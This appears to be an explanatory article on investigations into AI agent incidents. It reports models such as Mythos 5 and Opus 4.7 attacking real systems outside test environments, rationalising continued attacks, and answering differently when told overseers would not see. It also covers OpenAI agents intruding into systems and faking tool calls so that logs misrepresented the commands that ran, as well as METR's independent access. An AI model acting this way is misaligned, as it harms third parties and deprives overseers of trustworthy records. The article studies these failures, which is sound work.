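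Part of this gap may come from the test, because the fresh copies had to answer the question while the original model had other work to do. But inattention can't explain the 72%. The model could recognise the evidence, and something about its situation led it to read it differently. Anthropic's internal research model showed a smaller gap. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence as real while it was debating the question, compared with 66% when a separate copy saw each piece alone.

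This method is limited because models don't always write down everything that affects their choices. In simulated versions of UK AISI's incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found reasoning about harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, the model may never have considered the harm, or it may have done so without writing it down. Written reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer.

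### What the models answered

Investigators can also cut off a transcript partway through, insert a question from a person and see how the model replies. Anthropic did this at points throughout the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing its package, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it did so in almost none.

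The evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger in the meantime. Later, the harness replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary, and the figure jumped back to about 40%. The answers seem to have depended heavily on what the model had been doing and on how its context described it.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the test's operators wouldn't see. When it did admit some risk, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence.

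Small changes in wording can change the answers, as Anthropic acknowledges. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it didn't. The second question was more probing, but it also nearly gave away the answer. The research model also conceded at least some bias every time, after a question that described the bias in detail. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might have done the same.

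An auditor who asks the expenses agent about a wrong payment should repeat the question many times, in several wordings, and treat the answers as clues to check against the records.

### What changed the models' actions

Resampling lets investigators test what caused an action without relying on the model's own explanation. Suppose the expenses agent paid the wrong account in 30 of 100 restarts. The investigator could delete one sentence from the invoice and restart the agent another 100 times. If the agent then paid the wrong account only twice, the sentence probably helped cause the payment.

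Anthropic edited the incident transcripts in this way, and the table shows how often the agent carried on after each change. For Mythos 5, carrying on means acting outside the test environment; for Opus 4.7, it means any contact with the real company's system; and for the research model, it means failing to back off within ten actions.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Restarts in which the agent carried on |
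|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
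| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | A fictitious company name in place of the real one | 100% |
| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning stating that the target was real | 0% |

The stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of restarts in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its environment about as often as before. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of restarts.

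Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to being told that it had no permission. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted this. After the notice, most of its remaining contact was reading pages and data. A tester could therefore have reduced the harm from Opus 4.7 by stating clearly what was off limits, but hints that the systems were real would have done little to stop either model.

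When the research model was restarted from the point where it had originally stopped its attack, it backed off in only 5.5% of the restarts. Whether it would have stopped eventually depends on how much each decision to continue influenced the next. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

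Editing can also affect a model in ways the investigator didn't intend. Adding a neutral sentence to the research model's reasoning increased how often it backed off, from 5.5% to 14%, though some of that difference may be chance. The simulated tool results in longer restarts can't perfectly match the originals. And a restart begins after the model has taken many questionable actions, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern.

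Järviniemi and colleagues used resampling to compare Mythos 5's answers with its actions. They edited the harness's summary of the run, adding facts showing that the software maintainer under attack was a real person outside the test. It took about four additions, on average, before the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every restart they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 restarts. With so few restarts, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

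Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much.

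### What the models' activations suggested

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools to examine Mythos 5's activations for signs of doubt that the model hadn't written down. One turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. The other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

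The first tool's output described the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called it simulated, although the model's text expressed no doubt at those points. The second tool found activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

These differences are modest, and the first tool can invent things. Anthropic also used it on answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless, and 4% of them gave a stable sign of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so the description may just summarise the text. Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive on its own. Running the first tool on transcripts from a network that really was simulated would show how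 often it reports a real one.

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But resampling seems to be better evidence of causes, since it measures what the model does when the facts change. All the methods are less reliable because Anthropic used other models to classify much of the output and couldn't check every classification by hand. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

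### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic concluded from what the models had written that they had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. The later experiments gave reasons to doubt this explanation. Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence as real when shown each piece alone, and stronger evidence changed what it wrote without changing what it did. Its answers also contradicted each other, so they couldn't all be honest reports of one belief. The explanation fitted Opus 4.7 even less well, because it had recognised its target as a real company. When asked, it usually said that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

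The new diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness doesn't mean that the models lied. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The diagnosis also doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

Anthropic looked for the origin in training and found no single cause. Automated classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes across five models. The rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't consistently rewarding such reasoning.

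The company also took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained one branch on more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits. In 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 to 10 where lower is better, the half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new branch about 2.8. The extra tasks evidently help, but that doesn't establish what caused the problem, and nobody has explained why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its successors.

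### What outside investigators could see

A company that investigates its own model chooses which records to search, which experiments to run and what to publish. Outside investigators can check those choices only if the company gives them enough access.

OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate its July incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

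The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't question the model, resample it or examine its activations, and for most of the agents they had to rely on the records.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions. The investigators could describe the agents' actions and reasoning, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern or how well OpenAI had investigated it. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. OpenAI's limits therefore excluded a central part of what METR wanted to know.

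The investigation also covered only a short period. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI used a broader search and provided 1,196 more, with some overlap. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. The expenses agent's auditor could likewise pick 100 payments at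 random from the payment service's records and look for each one in the agent's transcripts.

The transcripts weren't entirely reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had faked a tool call, so that the record showed one command while another ran. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents overlooked data and invented differences between sets of transcripts. One didn't make clear that a change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception, but they weren't confident they would have noticed it. They say they couldn't have done this kind of investigation in the time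 they had without AI help.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents is broader. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident, which will provide a check on AISI's investigation of a failure of its own test.

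In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a wider arrangement under which a METR team has access much like an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few pre-agreed categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

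By early December, METR had apparently not published any findings on the four incidents, though it had published other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let the company veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had only its internal risk report as evidence.

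METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much better access. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers at least know the evidence exists, but they can't judge it. An incident report could have the same problem if the explanation for an agent's behavior lay in details of how a model was trained.

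### Is this independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

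To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These rules cover financial ties but not social ones.

The October terms came after SE Gyges's article and partly address it, because Anthropic gave up its veto and METR can object publicly to redactions. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a bank can't send its examiners away but METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic.

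Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and argue that OpenAI set a good precedent by letting them in early and repeatedly giving them more data. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove much of the pressure on investigators, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by declining to invite them again.
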